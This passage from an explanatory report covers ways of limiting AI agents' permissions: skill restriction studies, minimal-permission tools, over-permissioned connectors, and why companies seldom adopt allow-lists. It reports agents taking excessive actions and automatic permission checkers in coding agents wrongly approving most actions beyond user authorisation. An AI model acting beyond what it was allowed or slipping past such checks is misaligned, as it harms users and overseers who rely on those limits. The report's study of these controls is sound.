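How a company removes a permission also affects how much legitimate work its agents can still do. *SkillScope* (2026) compared two ways of restricting agents' skills. Deleting every action that was excessive for some task left only 57.8% of legitimate tasks working. Keeping each action available for requests that explicitly needed it left all 249 tasks working and reduced excessive actions by 89%. In *SkillGuard* (2026), which limits skills to declared permissions, task success fell by 6.5%, with no loss for Claude Code or Gemini CLI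 and a slight loss for Codex.

Task success also leaves out the burden on users, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured in *MiniScope*. Their software calculates the smallest set of permissions for each request and asks the user to confirm new ones. It added 1–6% to the running time, and in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Leading language models asked to choose the smallest set did so only 70–83% of the time, which is a concern for designs like Noyan's that rely on a model's prediction.

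Narrowing some connectors' permissions should not remove any of their functions. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only functions for reading emails but also requested permission to change and delete them.

### Why companies endorse allow-lists but seldom choose them

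An allow-list names the systems, data and actions an agent may use, and software outside the agent blocks everything else. Most respondents in the Illumio survey endorsed limiting access, but few listed "defining permitted actions" as a main control. Respondents could name only two controls, so some who didn't list it may still use allow-lists. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a smaller study of developers, 9 of 35 participants had restricted their agents' data or tools.

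This is partly because somebody complains the same day an allow-list blocks a legitimate task, but probably nobody finds out when it prevents a theft. McKerchar adds that every new connection means updating the list, which becomes a lot of work across many agents.

The company also has to decide what the agent may do, and often nobody has written this down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and stronger models didn't consistently do better. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs, so the checkers had no access to them. When the researchers stated the rules explicitly and ran the tasks again,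 none of the three agents even proposed an action that broke them.

That result is encouraging, though the researchers already knew the right rules for their test tasks. A company has to work out its own rules from records of an observe-only trial or from experiments like those of Luo and colleagues. This is hard for a general assistant, but the sales agent's list would have only three entries: read the open deals, read the sales inbox and post to one channel.
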